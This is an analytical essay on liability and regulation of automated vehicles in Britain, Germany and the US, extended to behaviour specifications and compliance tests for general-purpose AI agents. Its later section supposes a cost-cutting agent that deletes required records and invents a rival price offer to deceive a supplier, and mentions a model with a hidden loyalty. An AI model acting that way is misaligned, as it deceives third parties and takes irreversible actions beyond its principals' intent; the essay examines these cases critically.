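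The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a television programme on her phone and raised her eyes about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

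The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they didn't understand.

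Tempe fits the idea only in part. Uber was paying Vasquez, the only person convicted, to watch the road, and she could have done much more than she did. But Uber, not Vasquez, decided how the software would treat a pedestrian, whether the car could brake by itself, and how long one person would sit alone watching it. A different decision on any of these could have changed the outcome.

### An American driver at Level 2

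The rule that Level 2 drivers must pay attention throughout is clear, but research has found that people are bad at sustaining attention in this way. It also gets harder as the system improves, because a driver who sees a mistake every few minutes stays alert but may not if the mistakes come months apart.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

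The case that followed, *Benavides v. Tesla*, went to a jury in August 2025. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

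Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has asked the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that product liability law should not oblige carmakers to adopt non-standard features (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

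If the verdict stands, it will show that a driver's legal duty to watch the road doesn't automatically clear the company of liability. That would make a moral crumple zone less likely, but litigation is slow and expensive, and the jury reached its decision more than six years after the crash. NHTSA can act on a larger scale. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the agency concluded that Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

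### What the British rule prevents and what it costs

The British rule would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because neither was in an authorised self-driving vehicle and British law would have treated each as the driver. The rule does stop a company from selling a car that lets people look away and then blaming them for not watching. The Law Commissions also recommended making it a crime to market a driver assistance system in a way likely to convince drivers that it doesn't need monitoring. Parliament adopted such restrictions, which are probably more relevant to McGee's kind of crash than the immunity is.

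Users of authorised vehicles could still be blamed unfairly. A user who misses a badly designed alert could face prosecution for what the car does next, if the car behaves as its authorisation requires. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing alerts on a wide range of people, including tired ones. They could also treat a high rate of missed alerts as a defect in the car.

The main objection to the British rule is that it delays useful systems. A car might drive very safely in motorway traffic but be unable to detect sirens. France could allow the car's user to look away most of the time and listen for ambulances, whereas Britain would not authorise the car until it could detect sirens itself. The company could still sell the system as driver assistance, but customers would then have to watch the road, which is mostly what they would be paying to avoid.

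The Law Commissions took this objection seriously elsewhere. A substantial minority of respondents wanted every car to be able to leave the traffic lane after a missed transition demand. The Law Commissions refused, partly because the requirement might hold back self-driving vehicles for too long, and partly because even a human driver can't always find somewhere to stop on a motorway without a hard shoulder. They were willing to accept some risk to avoid delay, but not to make up for a system's limitations by giving people a duty they would often fail to perform.

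That seems the right place to compromise. A duty on users to notice sirens makes a system look safer than it is, because an ambulance still gets stuck behind every user who doesn't hear it. It is also uncertain how much delay would result. Mercedes and BMW gave up on Level 3 despite Germany's more permissive law, although this is only weak evidence, since a stricter law might have raised their costs further.

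### People who help from a distance

A vehicle with nobody in the driving seat may still need human help. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops because of an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to continue. The vehicle still drives itself, whereas in remote driving a person steers and brakes from elsewhere. The Law Commissions pointed out that an assistant could also make a fatal mistake, for example if the bag contained concrete.

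Germany's rules focus on the individual. The Technical Supervision is the person who approves a vehicle's proposed manoeuvres and can deactivate it. According to the Law Commissions, a 2021 decree requires this person to have a driving licence, a qualification as an engineer or technician in a relevant field, and training from the manufacturer. A person who meets these requirements probably understands the machine, but a technical qualification may not be the best preparation for judging whether a pedestrian is about to step off a kerb.

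Britain will instead license the organisation that oversees the journey. The Law Commissions thought safety would depend less on individual skill than on equipment, connections and workload, which the employer controls. Human factors specialists advising UNECE had found that video reaches remote operators late, and that a varying delay can be harder to handle than a constant one. They also found that people struggle to judge distance on a flat screen and may feel less urgency than they would in the vehicle, and that remote operators report boredom and motion sickness. For comparison, British air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two hours of work.

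Staffing is difficult because requests for help often arrive at the same time. Suppose 1,000 taxis each need one minute of assistance every ten hours. On average, fewer than two assistants will be busy at any moment, so five will usually be enough. But if a flash flood stops 100 taxis at once, the last of them will wait about 19 minutes for help and may block an ambulance during that time.

The Department for Transport wrote in 2025 that remote assistance tasks "should not be safety critical", and that the automated system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This aim is sensible but hard to reconcile with the work assistants do. The assistant in Austin only had to identify a school bus, but children's safety depended on the answer.

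The Law Commissions thought that regulators would probably let a remote assistant decide whether a vehicle should mount the pavement to make way for an ambulance. Whoever checks that the pavement is clear has a safety-critical job, even if the vehicle also detects pedestrians. A licensing authority could therefore require operators to measure how often their assistants are wrong, perhaps by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work.

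## Who answers for an automated driving decision

When a human driver injures a pedestrian, the driver's insurer usually pays, the police may prosecute the driver, and investigators can ask the driver what happened. A driver who made a mistake may also take more care next time. If nobody was driving, the law has to settle separately who compensates the victim, whom the state can punish, who must correct the system and who must explain what it did, and these may be different companies.

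UNECE's rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, report dangerous events and record data so that problems can be explained and corrected, but each country decides who pays and who can be punished. Britain created new legal roles for companies. Germany mainly extended the liability rules it already had for ordinary cars. The United States still relies on product liability and negligence law, which differs from state to state.

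### The companies that replace the driver in British law

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), which answers for how the vehicle drives itself. The ASDE is the company that put the vehicle forward for authorisation, and may be a carmaker, a software developer or a joint venture between them. Its responsibility continues after the sale, so if a city redesigns its junctions and the cars start making mistakes there, the ASDE has to deal with it, even though the cars haven't changed.

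An ASDE must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job, but the Act leaves the details to regulations. The Department for Transport suggested in December 2025 that regulators could look at criminal convictions and past insolvency. It wants the company to be able to afford any penalties and software updates throughout a vehicle's life, though a small company might rely partly on an overdraft or insurance. The Law Commissions also wanted the company to submit a safety case.

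If nobody on board can take over, a licensed no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator must oversee the journey and detect and respond to problems. The operator may be the ASDE itself, or a taxi firm that buys its vehicles from one. It will have to meet similar tests of reputation, finances and competence, and the Department for Transport suggests checking whether an applicant has misled regulators anywhere in the world. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if it causes a death.

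Both companies will contribute to some failures. A taxi might enter a bend too fast because of its software and then slide because the operator neglected the tyres. The regulator can't penalise the ASDE for a traffic infraction that the operator's breach "wholly caused", but the ASDE is still answerable if its software contributed. This gives each company less to gain from blaming the other.

### Who compensates the victim

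In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer of an automated vehicle liable to anyone who suffers damage in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. That can include the person in the driving seat, whom ordinary compulsory insurance doesn't cover. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that its software was defective or that anybody was negligent. The insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer or another driver.

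The insurer owes less if the victim was partly to blame. If a pedestrian suffers £100,000 of harm and a court finds her 25% responsible, she receives £75,000. The same reduction could apply to a car owner who is injured after failing to install an update.

Under section 7 of the German *Road Traffic Act*, a vehicle's holder must compensate people the vehicle injures in operation, even if the holder did nothing wrong. The holder (*Halter*) is the person or company that keeps the vehicle for its own use, such as a private owner or a taxi firm. The only general exception to this liability is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, so a software error wouldn't qualify.

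Under this liability, the holder owes at most €10 million for deaths and injuries in one automated-driving accident and €2 million for property damage, twice the limits for ordinary driving. If three victims each have a claim for €5 million, they share the €10 million and receive about €3.3 million each. To get the rest, they must prove that somebody was negligent or that the product was defective.

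The German rule also gives less protection to people in the driving seat. It excludes anyone who was "active in the operation" of the vehicle, which normally includes the driver, and German law still treats the user of a Level 3 system as the driver. If the system crashes the car, that user would probably have to claim against the manufacturer, whereas a British user-in-charge could claim from the insurer.

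In Germany, the driver is also liable, unless the driver was not at fault. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the Technical Supervision doesn't count as a driver but may be liable under general tort law. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects in its product, and Germany has no liability regime specifically for companies that supply only the software.

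In the United States, the victim of a crash generally has to prove a defect or negligence, although some states provide limited no-fault insurance. For a design defect, many courts ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. For driving software, answering that question can take expert witnesses and months of work. For negligence, the victim must show that a person or company failed to take reasonable care, such as an operator that ignored a known fault.

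Many victims settle before a court decides who is responsible. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the pedestrian its taxi had dragged, but her case had attracted national attention and Cruise had General Motors' financial backing. Someone with a lesser injury, such as a broken wrist, may not find a lawyer willing to pay for an analysis of the software.

### A duty of care for the computer driver

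*Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), by law professor William Widen and Phil Koopman, proposes making such claims easier by having the law treat the computer driver as owing other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, the manufacturer would pay.

Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a cyclist. In a product liability case, the cyclist's lawyers might have to find out why the software missed the light and describe a better design. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, they would instead show that the light was red and the car went through it. Courts have handled such cases for a century, and a jury doesn't need to understand neural networks to decide one. The computer would have a duty of care only so that a court could hold the manufacturer responsible. It would not become a legal person in any wider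 sense, so it couldn't own property or go to prison.

An early American case came close to testing whether a car can owe a duty of care. In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors for negligence after a collision with one of Cruise's cars in San Francisco. General Motors accepted in its reply that the car had to use reasonable care in driving. The parties settled, so the court never decided the question.

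A driver with thirty years of perfect driving still has to pay damages for running a red light and injuring a cyclist. Manufacturers can object that their vehicles might crash far less than people do, so it may seem unfair to call one negligent for an occasional mistake that no person would make, but the law already treats people this way.

A better objection is that the human standard may be too low. A car with radar may detect a pedestrian in fog whom no person could see. If the car hits him anyway, a reasonable human driver might have done the same, so the computer wouldn't be negligent. The victim would then have to rely on product liability, which is a good reason to add the new duty to existing law instead of replacing that law.

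### Whom the state can punish

British law will use a similar comparison with a human driver. An authorised vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence if a person were controlling it. Software has no intentions to examine, so the regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's state of mind.

That assumption may help the developer whose vehicle mounts the kerb to let an ambulance pass. The ban in the Highway Act 1835 covers only *wilful* driving on a footpath, so a vehicle probably can't commit an infraction under it. Only the Road Traffic Act 1988 would then apply, and it has the emergency exception.

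If a vehicle commits an infraction, the regulator will usually start with advice or a warning. It can also order the ASDE to prevent a repeat, make it compensate road users, impose a financial penalty, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Law Commissions preferred these sanctions to prosecution, which can be slow, expensive and uncertain.

Ministers have not yet set the maximum penalty. The Department for Transport described three existing models: 10% of turnover, as for gas companies; a fixed £2 million, as for some breaches of wireless telegraphy law; and the higher of £17.5 million and 4% of worldwide turnover, as in data protection law. For a company with a worldwide turnover of £5 billion, the maximum would be £500 million, £2 million or £200 million respectively. The company would take in £2 million in about three and a half hours, so that limit would hardly deter it.

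Parliament kept criminal punishment mainly for companies that mislead the regulator. Section 24 enacts what the Law Commissions called a duty of candour. An ASDE or operator commits an offence if it supplies false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to supply required safety information. Information is relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but a company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions.

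Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Regulations may also require the company to nominate a person to be responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, the nominated person does too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are liable only if they consented to or connived in the offence. A company might therefore nominate someone with an impressive title but little power to find out what its engineers know. That person would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. The nominee must agree to the nomination, but regulators would be wise to insist on someone senior enough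 to stop a misleading report.

Germany doesn't hold companies criminally liable, although authorities can fine them. Prosecutors can charge individuals with negligently causing death or injury. As CMS notes, criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but how it applies to automated driving is still unclear.

American prosecutors can charge both companies and individuals. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. Under federal law, people who intentionally mislead NHTSA about defects that have caused death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years. The longest British sentence is comparable, but an honest company is safer under the American law because prosecutors must prove intent.

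### Who corrects the system and who explains it

Only the company that controls the software can fix it. In the United States, it does so through a recall. In Britain, a compliance notice can specify either the steps the ASDE must take or the result it must achieve, with a deadline. In Germany, the manufacturer must show throughout the vehicle's development and use that its electronics are secure against attack. If the manufacturer learns that somebody has tampered with a vehicle, it must tell the approval authority and take action. The vehicle's holder, such as a taxi firm, must maintain it but can't rewrite software the holder didn't develop.

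Explaining a decision takes data, and countries differ on what a company must keep and for how long.

| | What someone must record | How long they must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| UNECE guidelines, as drafted in 2025 | When the system starts and stops driving, human interventions, emergency manoeuvres and collisions; more detail, including sensor data, around a collision | No set period |
| Britain, under consideration | The data points from the UNECE guidelines that insurers need to decide claims | 39 months |
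| Germany, driverless vehicles | Location, software version, speed and outside commands, among other things, when the Technical Supervision intervenes or the vehicle has an accident, a near miss or an unplanned lane change | Depends on the purpose |
| California | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years |

The Law Commissions based the British figure on the three years a person usually has to bring a personal injury claim, plus three months to retrieve the data. Storing data for a long time costs money and creates privacy risks, but the basic records are short lines of text, so the Department for Transport expects the burden to be small.

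The German list is better suited to investigating driving decisions, because it covers near misses. If a taxi swerves around a child without touching her, a collision recorder may not save anything. But a recording mainly shows what the vehicle did. To find out why, an investigator may need to run the same software on the same sensor data. A company that releases an update every week would have to keep about 170 old versions to allow this for any crash in the past 39 months.

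British regulators will be able to demand documents and interview a company's staff, including people with no other connection to Britain. Prosecutors generally can't use interview answers against the person who gave them, unless the case is about misleading or obstructing the regulator. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents without assigning blame, as Britain's air accident investigators do. This separation is useful because engineers who expect to be prosecuted have good reason to say little. However, the agency that authorises vehicles is also likely to help police them afterwards, and it may be slow to conclude that a vehicle it approved is dangerous.

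Victims also want an explanation. In Germany they can ask the holder for the stored data they need for a claim, and in the United States their lawyers can obtain documents through the courts. The British plans concentrate on giving data to regulators and insurers. A victim who is paid promptly may therefore learn less about what happened than one who has to sue.

### One collision in three countries

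Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a driverless taxi in a narrow street. A remote assistant looks through the taxi's cameras and approves a plan to mount the pavement. The software mistakes a man crouching by a wall for a rubbish bin, and the taxi hits him. He will need care for life, and his losses come to 12 million pounds, euros or dollars. One company developed the system and another operates the taxi. A month earlier, the developer's engineers had seen the same mistake in testing, but the developer told the regulator that the tests had found no problems.

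| | Britain, once the 2024 Act is in force | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim | The taxi's insurer pays £12 million and can then claim against the developer | The operator, as holder, owes €10 million without fault; the last €2 million depends on proving negligence or a defect | The developer, the operator or both, if he proves a defect or negligence or they settle |
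| Who faces sanctions from regulators | The developer, and the operator if it broke its licence conditions | The authorities can restrict or withdraw permission to operate the taxi and can fine the companies | NHTSA can seek a recall from the developer, and the state may suspend a company's permit |
| Who could go to prison | The developer's nominated person, and managers who agreed to the false statement | Anyone whose negligence caused the injury, possibly including the assistant | Anyone who intentionally misled NHTSA |
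| Who corrects the software | The developer | The developer | The developer |

The victim's position is strongest in Britain, where the same insurer pays whether the assistant or the software was at fault, so he doesn't need to know which it was. In Germany he can recover most of his losses from the operator, but he has to prove much more to get the rest. In the United States he may wait years, though he might receive more than his losses if a jury awards punitive damages.

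The assistant's position also varies by country. A German prosecutor could ask whether a careful person would have noticed the man on the screen. The British regulator would first ask whether the operator had given the assistant good equipment and enough time. The false statement matters most under the British Act, which makes the statement itself a crime. In Germany it would mainly be evidence that someone at the developer knew about the danger.

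Most of the British column would not apply if this collision happened in Britain now. The provisions on ASDEs, operator licences, sanctions, candour and inspectors were not in force on 11 June 2026. Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May, but the civil sanctions for breaking permit rules were not brought into force with them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Authorities can still vary, suspend or withdraw a permit. By late July the government had not responded to the evidence it gathered on the wider framework, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

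The insurer's duty to pay has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on a list that the transport secretary keeps. Ministers do not appear to have listed any by early December 2026. Anyone harmed by a pilot vehicle would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law and the operator's insurance.

### When no individual is to blame

A person who kills a pedestrian through dangerous driving may go to prison, but if software does the same, the company may only have to pay a penalty and release an update. Bereaved families could reasonably feel that the law treats the second death as less serious, and a rich company could treat penalties as a cost of doing business.

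Punishing an engineer would often be unfair. Hundreds of people may have worked on the software, and a bad outcome can result from several decisions that each looked sensible. Prosecutions would also encourage staff to hide mistakes that other companies could learn from. Withdrawing a company's authorisation can hurt it more than any fine, because it stops a whole fleet from earning money.

The candour offences answer only part of the objection, since they apply to individuals who conceal a danger. Managers who cut the time for testing and accurately tell the regulator commit no offence under section 24, even if someone later dies. The regulator should then refuse or suspend the authorisation. If it doesn't, prosecutors can still use the general law of manslaughter, including a 2007 Act on deaths that result from gross failures in how senior managers run a company. Convictions of large companies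 under that Act have been rare, so this is the weakest part of the British scheme.

### When the company disappears

If a developer sells cars and then goes bankrupt, victims of later crashes could still claim from the cars' insurers in Britain or holders in Germany. In the United States, they may be able to claim only on whatever insurance the company bought. California deals with this by requiring companies to show they can pay at least $5 million in damages before it gives them a permit.

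Even when victims are compensated, somebody still has to fix security holes in the cars and adapt their software to new road layouts. If the ASDE no longer exists, the 2024 Act lets ministers withdraw the authorisation through a special procedure. This protects the public but leaves owners with cars that can't legally drive themselves. Ministers could reduce the problem by making each ASDE set aside money for updates or arrange for another company to take over. That would raise costs for small firms, and the Department for Transport is anxious not to discourage new entrants. Large companies can leave too. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, about a year after the dragging incident.

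### When nobody can prove what the software did

Driving software that learns from data may contain no single line of code that caused a crash. The company may also have replaced the software many times before a claim reaches court. This matters much less to victims in Britain and Germany, who can receive compensation without explaining the software. In Britain, the insurer has to explain the software when trying to recover the money. An insurer can do this more easily than a victim because it can hire experts and compare hundreds of similar claims.

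If insurers usually fail to recover the cost of claims from developers, though, vehicle owners will pay for developers' mistakes through their premiums, and developers will have less reason to prevent them. The Law Commissions saw problems with how British product liability law treats software and recommended a review, but they didn't think automated vehicles had to wait for it. A 2024 EU directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

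Courts can also infer a cause without fully understanding it. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers who had kept selling a leather spray after it made users ill. Scientists had not identified the harmful substance, but the court accepted that the spray was the cause because other explanations had been ruled out. A similar argument could work if a fleet starts hitting kerbs the day after an update and stops when the company reverses the update. The argument is much harder to make after a single crash that nobody can reproduce.

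## Specifying the behaviour of general-purpose AI agents

The rules for automated driving depended on conditions that most AI agents don't meet. A vehicle drives in a limited domain under one body of traffic law, and a regulator can compare it with human drivers, count its crashes and make the company behind it change the software. No regulator has yet applied any of the four approaches to general-purpose agents, so every claim about how well the approaches would work for them is an inference.

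AI agents already have behaviour specifications, but their developers write them, not regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should act, and Microsoft released a draft of its own in September 2026. These documents closely resemble the ethics policies that Britain once considered requiring car developers to publish.

### Five conditions that helped on the road

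The biggest difference from automated driving is that general-purpose agents have no ODD. UNECE could use a formula for cars cutting in on a motorway because its regulation kept pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic out of the domain. An agent with an email account and a company credit card can affect anyone it can write to or pay. Developers can restore some limits by building narrower agents, and Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that "tend towards the domain specific" over ones with open-ended autonomy. An agent that only handles refunds for one shop, for example, has a short list of tools and a maximum payment. But a car can detect snow and stop, whereas the refund agent may not recognise when a customer's message is outside its job, such as a report that a product has injured a child.

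Traffic law covers nearly everything a car does, and everyone on the same road follows the same rules. An agent that manages a firm's purchasing may have to deal with contract, tax, data protection and competition law on the same day, in several countries. Many of these laws also depend on what somebody knew or intended. British regulators will avoid that problem for cars by disregarding state of mind. If they did the same for agents, no agent could commit the equivalent of fraud, because fraud requires dishonesty.

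Most office work has no human baseline like the one for driving. Researchers could compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, but nobody records how often purchasing managers mislead suppliers. Harm is also harder to count in office work. A crash leaves damage and usually witnesses, whereas a firm that wrongly cancels a contract will at first see a saving in its accounts.

Agents come closest to meeting the last condition, that the maker controls updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every customer at once. However, businesses that build agents on the model add their own instructions and tools, so the developer controls only part of an agent's behaviour. If the developer has released the model for download, it can't recall the copies.

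### An agent told to cut a firm's costs

Suppose a small food manufacturer tells an agent to save £50,000 a year and gives it access to the company's email, accounts and files. The agent finds that it could reach the target by cancelling a £30,000 contract for maintaining the refrigerators, deleting old records that cost £5,000 a year to store, and saving £15,000 on packaging by falsely telling the supplier that a rival has offered a lower price.

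The firm might welcome the first two actions. The maintenance contract may duplicate a warranty, or it may be the only thing keeping the food safe. The records may be useless, or they may be accounts that British companies generally have to keep for six years. The invented offer is different because the agent already has the information that shows it is false, and a supplier who agreed to a lower price because of it might be able to undo the deal and claim damages.

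The table shows the likely results of applying each approach to these acts.

| | Cancelling the contract | Deleting the records | Inventing an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-style prohibition | No sensible ban, since the firm may want to end contracts | A ban on permanent deletion without approval would work | A ban is easy to write but hard to check |
| Careful and competent professional | Would find out what the contract covers | Would find out how long the firm must keep them | Unclear, because some negotiators bluff |
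| Numerical test and safety case | Testers would need to know the business | Easy to test | Testable, if testers can tell a lie from a hard bargain |
| Correction after harm | Quick, if the refrigerators fail | Possibly years later, when a tax inspector asks | Possibly never |

The prohibition on deletion works well because the firm can enforce it by not giving the agent permission to delete anything. The prohibition will sometimes be wrong, since storing junk costs money, but Germany's Ethics Commission accepted the same kind of error when it put people above property. A rule against deception is harder to enforce than the German statute's rule on personal characteristics. An engineer can try to keep age out of a car's collision software, but a language model has no separate part that handles deception. Inspectors would also need to decide whether the agent may write "we are looking at other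 suppliers" after opening one rival's website.

A professional standard handles the contract best, because a competent manager would ask an engineer about the refrigerators first. English courts have for decades judged professionals by the ordinary skill of their own profession. But this agent does the work of a purchasing manager, an accountant and a records clerk in one afternoon, and those occupations have different habits. Its decisions can also have effects that one person's decisions rarely have. If 10,000 firms use the same agent and it recommends that they all drop the same supplier, the supplier may go bankrupt, even though each decision looked competent by itself.

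For a numerical test, a developer could create simulated firms and give each one records that it must keep. If the agent completes 1,000 trials without deleting any of these records, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3% (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an agent doing a million such jobs a month could still wrongly delete records about 3,000 times. Lowering this limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for software but would be very expensive for cars. The main difficulty is showing that the simulated firms resemble the actual customers, who may use the agent for almost anything.

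Correction after harm depends on somebody noticing the harm. The refrigerators will probably break down within a year or two, and the firm will complain. But the packaging supplier has no reason to complain, because it believes that the rival offer was real.

### What the developers' documents require

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the spec has a small set of hard rules that customers can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. When instructions conflict, a chain of command puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's.

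The 2025 version of the Spec contained something similar to an ODD. OpenAI (2025) required the model and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. It suggested recording this scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Every scope had to include a time limit, after which the model would stop. But a vehicle's developer sets the ODD and a regulator can examine it, while an agent's user agrees the scope of each task, perhaps in a hurry.

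In one of the Spec's examples, which closely resembles the food manufacturer's case, a user asks the model to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to show the list first and archive the emails instead, because a mistake would be hard to undo. The same approach to the firm's records would keep most of the saving if archive storage is cheap. The 2025 version treated deception as a high-risk activity that needed explicit authorisation. So a firm could apparently have authorised the invented offer, unless the offer broke a higher rule, such as the one against violating the law.

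OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models increasingly meet situations their instructions don't cover, so they need to understand people's intentions and values. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant professional norms. These changes bring the Spec closer to Britain's general standard, although it keeps its firm limits.

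Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He regretted that controlling side effects is no longer a hard rule, so a user can explicitly override it, but he said this may make little practical difference because users could already authorise most side effects. He welcomed other parts, including the guidance that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating the task. Under this guidance, our agent couldn't ask another agent to delete the records.

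Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement, with a short list of absolute limits. It tells Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for how its situation differs. This is very close to the British standard. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution therefore rules out the invented offer fairly clearly, but lets the agent bargain hard.

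Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models is 37 pages long and is meant to guide them from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was "a constitution of sorts" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft has asked for comments on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is a useful instruction for an agent with a savings target, because an agent that finds only £35,000 of acceptable savings should report £35,000, even if that is below its target.

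### The objections of 2019

When Britain's Law Commissions asked about compulsory ethics policies, opponents expected companies to publish marketing material. The Model Spec is more specific than that, and pairs many of its rules with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, so a reader can often tell whether a model has broken a rule. But Mowshowitz thought that many of the new examples had obvious answers and gave little guidance on difficult cases. A company is also unlikely to publish a policy it is ashamed of. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan gives the example of a model with a secret loyalty to somebody, which no published spec would mention.

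Many respondents also didn't want companies to compete on ethical policy. AI developers do compete on it, which has some advantages. Chan points out that parents who dislike how one model is meant to treat children can choose another. The packaging supplier has no such choice, because its customer chose the agent. A pedestrian near someone else's driverless car has no choice either, which was one of Germany's main reasons for legislating.

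The best argument for publication was that investigators could compare a vehicle's behaviour in a crash with its developer's policy. OpenAI now gives nearly the same reason for having a Spec: people who know what the company intended can tell whether a model's odd behaviour is deliberate or a mistake. If an agent invents a rival offer, for example, the developer should fix the model if its document forbids this, and critics can ask the developer to change the document if it allows it.

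The UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), prepared by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, later developed this idea for cars. It recommended that each developer write a "Safe and Ethical Operational Concept" setting out the principles that govern the vehicle's design and behaviour, and publish a summary in consultation with the authority that authorises the vehicle. No authority has to approve the Model Spec or the constitution, and the companies that wrote them can change them at any time.

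Chan explains that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI submit their specs to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. They may also have to document how well their models follow the parts of those specs related to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation. They probably wouldn't have to document whether an agent lies to one supplier about a price, because that is unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

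*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers around the world are starting to publish specs, but that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. The paper offers some guidance and lists eight open problems.

### How well models follow the documents

OpenAI published its own measurements in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

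| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Models from GPT-5 onwards follow the Spec more consistently than earlier ones. It is less clear whether models have improved since then, because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. That gap is only about 12 conversations, so it could be chance, and the highest-scoring model was also the grader. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test doesn't weight clauses by importance, and writing three poems instead of one counts as a failure just as revealing private data does.

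The test's main limitation for agents is that it covers only text conversations in simple, everyday situations. OpenAI measures agents' behaviour with other, internal tests. Chan found a similar gap in the published safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The report covered destructive actions on data but didn't clearly include a test of whether the model would pause for approval when it should.

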